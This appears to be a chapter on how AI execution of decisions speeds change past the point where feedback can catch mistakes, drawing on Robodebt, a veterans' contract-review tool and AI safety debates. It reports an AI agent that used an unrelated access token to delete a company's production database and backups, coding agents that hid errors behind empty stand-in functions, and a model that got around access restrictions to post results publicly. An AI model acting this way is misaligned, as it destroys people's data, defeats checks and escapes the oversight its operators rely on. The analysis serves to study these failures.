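Comparing AI forecasts with trial results takes time, and a government that also lets AI systems carry out its decisions may not leave enough time for it. In the earlier example, a city moved 1,000 households a month to a payment system that underpaid everyone, and stopped the error after three months, when it had reached 3,000 households. Suppose an AI system moves 1,000 households an hour instead. The steps are the same size, and the city still needs three months to notice and stop the error, but the system moves all 100,000 households in 100 hours, just over four days. Each household gets three underpayments, for a total of 300,000 underpayments, the same as if the city had moved everyone at once.

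Smaller steps would not help, because moving one household every 3.6 seconds still moves 1,000 an hour. The city could limit the error to 3,000 households only by stopping the moves within three hours, according to the earlier formula, which multiplies step size, frequency and feedback delay. Households that receive their benefit monthly would have no reason to complain that soon.

Small steps protect people at this speed only if each step begins after the results of the last are known. The earlier plan of moving 1,000 households, then 10,000, then the rest, with three months between steps, protects people just as well when the software is fast. The plan takes six months and about four days, and nearly all of that is waiting, so a system ten times as fast would finish less than four days sooner.

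Speed is more useful for correcting mistakes. Once the city understands the error, the system can correct all 100,000 records in about four days, while clerks working at the old pace would need more than eight years. But correcting the records does not give a family back a flat it has already lost.

### What people add when they carry out a decision

An executor is the person, agency or AI system that carries out someone else's decision. Human executors take time, ask what an instruction means, notice cases it does not fit, and sometimes refuse. This execution friction, even when nobody had planned it, gave governments time to notice mistakes.

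Suppose a rule stops housing benefit for anyone who misses a monthly deadline for submitting payslips, and 5 per cent of recipients get their payslips too late to meet it. A caseworker who handles 20 households a day has a 64 per cent chance of seeing a late payslip on her first day, and a 95 per cent chance by the end of her third. She can phone the employer, accept the payslip late and tell her supervisor that the rule has a problem. Software that applies the rule to the letter stops the payments in the same cases.

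Research on how officials carry out policy suggests that such adjustments are normal. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers effectively make policy, because they decide how general rules apply to particular people. Trade unions take advantage of the need for such judgment when they work to rule. Their members follow every written instruction exactly, and the work slows down or stops.

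Refusal is rarer but can matter more. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he distrusted the new system and thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had probably triggered the alarm.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what can happen when a government removes this friction. From 2016 its welfare agency used software to look for overpaid benefits by spreading people's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in half a year and was unemployed for the other half appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year, and so to have claimed benefits dishonestly. Staff used to check such cases with employers. Without that check, the agency went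 from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Newspapers were reporting false debts within months, but the government kept using the method until late 2019, when it faced a court challenge. It had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from more than 430,000 people. The software was simple and involved no AI. Most of the delay in correcting the mistake came from officials who would not act on the complaints.

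### When friction does harm

Friction also stops good policies. In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky followed a federal programme in Oakland, California, that was supposed to spend $23 million on public works and create about 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed Black residents. Hardly anyone opposed it, but three years later it had created few jobs. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements the programme needed. If each is 99 per cent likely and they are independent, the chance of getting all 70 is about 49 per cent.

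This calculation makes government look more hopeless than it is, because officials can try again after a refusal, as Elinor Bowen pointed out in 1982. If each agreement is 95 per cent likely, a programme that gets one attempt at each has about a 3 per cent chance of obtaining all 70. With two independent attempts at each, it has an 84 per cent chance. But second attempts make people without work wait longer.

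Officials can also use their discretion to protect an abuse. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Local officials in the South delayed, demanded further proceedings and sometimes openly refused to comply. Ten years later, only about 2 per cent of Black children there attended school with white children. An executor that followed the ruling to the letter would have served those children much better than the officials did, despite their local knowledge.

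AI systems can supply some friction too, since current models can ask questions, report odd cases and refuse requests. But copies of one model may all overlook the same problem. If each of 100 caseworkers independently has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a bad order, the chance that at least one objects is 87 per cent. With 100 copies of a single model under the same instructions, it may be little more than 2 per cent. An agency can raise that chance by using different models and instructing some of them to look for objections. It can also require the system to pass unusual cases to a person who has time to read them.

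### A list of contracts in two days

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, used AI to help review its contracts in 2025. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained the program and interviewed its author, Sahil Lavingia. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk. An order from President Donald Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and Lavingia thought nobody could read 90,000 of them in that time. He started writing the program on 17 March and finished the first version the next day.

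The tool assessed each contract using roughly its first 2,500 words. Its instructions did not explain how the department worked or which services the law required. It put the value of more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It also selected a contract for internet service. ProPublica attributes this to unclear and conflicting instructions about what counted as supporting patient care.

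The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of these, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device that researchers used to develop cancer treatments. This does not prove the tool caused those cancellations. Lavingia said staff reviewed every contract before ending it and corrected the tool's errors, and the department said its experts and senior staff carried out several reviews.

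Those reviews may have given little protection. If a proper review takes two hours, 2,000 contracts need 4,000 hours, or about a month's work for 25 people. One employee recalled having only a few hours to defend a contract even before the tool existed, when an internal email limited each defence to 255 characters, or about 40 words. Many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. If those conditions continued, staff would have struggled to pass on what they knew, even though the process officially included them.

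The department also made it hard for outsiders to find mistakes. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate committee overseeing the department counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than were on the lists it had disclosed. Lavingia published his code, however, and some contractors who saw it asked him why they had lost their contracts or how to keep them. Lindblom would have called them watchdogs, but they could act only because they had learned that the tool existed.

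### Nine seconds

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software manages bookings for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, had given the agent a routine task in a test version of the system. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a problem with login details, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live data. The volume also held the backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

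The next morning, people came to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and helped his customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* in the British trade magazine *Computing*. Tom's Hardware reported that the cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data.

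The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested, but this did not prevent the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can write a plausible but inaccurate account of its actions.

Railway used to give people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly had no such protection. Abdelwahab, writing on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says Railway has since extended the 48 hours to both. He recommends designs that "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". He also argues that a person usually knows a test system from a live one and stops to ask for help after a mistake, while an agent tends to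 carry on.

Railway has an obvious interest in emphasising the agent's role, and people make the same mistake. In January 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted files from the wrong server late at night. He stopped within seconds, but almost everything was gone. GitLab lost about six hours of data, and would have lost more if he had not happened to make a copy earlier that day. In both cases, the outcome depended much more on whether a usable copy existed than on how quickly anyone noticed the mistake. The producers of a Swedish television series seem to have been less lucky, losing "hundreds of days" of work and postponing the premiere, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*.

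### A large change in eleven days

Fast execution does not have to be reckless. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. With up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once, the translation took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of computing. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had an interest in a good result, but he describes the failures in detail.

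Sumner considered translating the program piece by piece and decided against it, because he would have needed temporary code to connect the old parts to the new ones. He therefore broke Popper's rule about changing one thing at a time. He protected the work in other ways:

1. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.
2. For each change, at least two further copies of Claude looked for errors. They saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and their instructions told them to assume it was wrong.
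3. Bun already had a large set of automatic tests, which made more than a million checks on some types of computer. They were written in a language separate from both Zig and Rust, so he could run the same tests on the old and new versions.
4. He adopted the new code as the main version on 14 May but did not release it to the public immediately.

Sumner caught early problems quickly because he was watching. About two minutes into the full run, the agents started to interfere with one another's work, so he stopped them from using the commands responsible. Later, some agents got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours.

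The tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known ones that the translation introduced, all since fixed. One of them lowered the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. But the new version also fixed 128 older bugs. In July, Willison (2026) found that the latest public release was still the old Zig version, while Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, already used the new one. Most of Bun's other users therefore still had a working version while the new one was tested in real use.

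Sumner wanted the new program to behave like the old one, so he could check nearly everything by comparing the two. A government reform rarely comes with a million tests, because it is supposed to change what happens to people and nobody knows the right answers in advance.

The city could still borrow his method for its payment system, because the new system should pay each household the same as the old one. It could have both systems calculate next month's payments for all 100,000 households and compare the results before sending any money. The underpayment would show up the same day and cost nobody anything. The comparison would not have caught the mistake about late payslips, however, because both systems could apply a bad rule correctly.

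### Faults found faster than people can repair them

AI can also help find mistakes faster, but that doesn't help much if repairs can't keep up. Since April 2026, Anthropic has run Project Glasswing, in which it and its partners use its models to search important software for security flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the project's published figures by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck.

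| On 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported as found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public register | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Sent to the software's maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Only about 4 per cent of the 5,276 flaws count as fixed. The project had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

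Part of the delay comes from checking. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, and it offers a tool that lets maintainers check findings themselves. This passes the work on to maintainers, who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws.

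These figures understate the project's usefulness. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that they cover only open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. They leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. In May, Anthropic reported that one partner's latest release contained more than five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Large companies can assign paid engineers to the work and have the authority to change their own products, while the maintainer of a free program may only have evenings to work on it.

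A government could create the same kind of backlog. Suppose AI monitoring sends a welfare agency 100 genuine faults a week and its staff can repair 40. After a year, 3,120 faults are waiting, and the feedback delay for a new one at the back of the queue is 78 weeks, even though the AI system may have found it in seconds. The agency can repair the most harmful faults first and use AI for some of the repairs. If it still falls behind, it should make changes more slowly, since each change brings new faults.

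### Whether AI's own mistakes can be corrected

The cases so far involved mistakes that people could notice and, mostly, repair. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this will remain true as AI systems become more capable. Much of their disagreement is about how likely a dangerous kind of AI is to first cause a smaller failure that people notice and survive, and how likely people are to then respond well enough. If the first probability is 90 per cent and the second is 80 per cent, the chance of avoiding the worst outcome is 72 per cent, which is far too low if that outcome is permanent.

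OpenAI is optimistic about the first probability. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AI advances through a series of gradually more useful systems, so developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. The company therefore releases systems in stages, which it calls iterative deployment. It used to expect a sudden leap, and at first withheld the language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that some failures could be irrecoverable.

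An episode in 2026 shows how correction by small steps is supposed to work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. While a limited number of staff were using it, the model got around restrictions on outside access and posted a result on a public website. Earlier tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour. OpenAI suspended access, made new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that checks a whole series of actions instead of each one separately. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

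The limited trial worked well here, but even a small trial can have irreversible effects. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the result and built on it. The result was only a way to train small language models in fewer steps, so no harm came of this.

The second probability depends on whether companies stop when they see a warning. OpenAI did stop in this case, though suspending a model that only staff use costs much less than withdrawing one with millions of paying customers. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had already objected that the company's approach favours releasing a model unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). The biologists who first worked with recombinant DNA started with strict rules instead.

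The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect failures to stay recoverable for a different reason. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In terms of the formula, they are counting on this friction to keep the speed of change low. They also recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harms it cannot predict. The veterans' department had a working tool within two days, and PocketOS's agent needed only a forgotten token, so friction can disappear quickly in particular places. But the damage at PocketOS was local and Railway recovered the data, which is the kind of result Narayanan and Kapoor would hope for.

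In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI system able to overpower humanity has to be safe the first time, because nobody would be left to correct a failure. They compare it to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch. They say lessons from weaker systems will not be enough, because a system too weak to escape human control may behave well for reasons that no longer apply once it is strong enough to escape. They want governments to agree to stop the development of systems that could overpower humanity.

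OpenAI's episode is good evidence that developers can learn from systems they are able to switch off, but it doesn't settle this dispute, because Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about systems that nobody can switch off. They may be wrong that such a system would turn against people, or that it could arrive without a serious warning. But until an unrecoverable failure happened, a long record of recoverable ones would look much the same whether or not they were right. Developers should therefore have stronger evidence than a good record before they build a system that could escape their control.

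In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney, who leads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, puts his hopes in better institutions. The title comes from a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann on surviving nuclear weapons and other new technologies. Correct decisions are a higher standard than Popper or Lindblom set, since they assumed that many decisions would be wrong. Watney is closer to them when he asks for institutions that keep mistakes "fixable, not permanent".

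He gives a good example of why fixed rules are risky. Two or three years ago, by his account, safety researchers mostly wanted their own research included in the text used to train AI models, so that the models would learn what people wanted. Now many want it left out, because models can also learn from it how to evade safeguards. A law requiring the earlier practice might now be doing harm.

Watney would support measures that seem radical today if the evidence for them arrived quickly, and does not want governments to be "staid and incrementalist". He proposes independent auditors, a body to investigate AI accidents, and a public laboratory to find out early what the strongest models can do. He also thinks governments may have to fit a decade of trial and error into a few years. They can speed up hiring, drafting and analysis, and try several approaches at once. But they cannot make the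 effects of a reform appear sooner, and his proposals would do little about a first failure too severe to recover from.

### Which assumptions still hold

Popper and Lindblom's case for small steps rests on assumptions that AI execution affects in different ways.

| Assumption | When AI systems carry out decisions |
|---|---|
| People learn what a measure does from experience of similar ones | Still holds |
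| People can trace effects more easily when little else changes | Still holds, but software can change many rules in an hour |
| Each step tests the predictions behind the last | Holds only if the next step waits for results |
| Watchdogs can object before much harm occurs | Holds only if they get notice and time |
| Small steps limit the damage by themselves | Fails once the steps come faster than feedback |
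| Executors will notice cases that a rule does not fit | Fails unless someone designs it in |
| People can correct a mistake afterwards | Fails if the harm is permanent |

Deliberate pauses can make the third and fourth assumptions hold again, and some can be short. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped drive the price of an important American share contract down by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. The Chicago exchange's computers then halted trading in it for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. Five seconds was enough because traders and their programs could respond almost immediately. A change to a monthly benefit needs a pause of at least a month, and a change in how schools teach reading may need a pause of years.

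Pauses also delay good policies, as friction did in Oakland, so a government should save long pauses for changes that could do serious or lasting harm. It might let an AI system correct misspelt addresses immediately, but make it wait two weeks before stopping any family's benefit. During that time, someone has to phone the family or look at the payslip, and needs the authority to cancel the decision.
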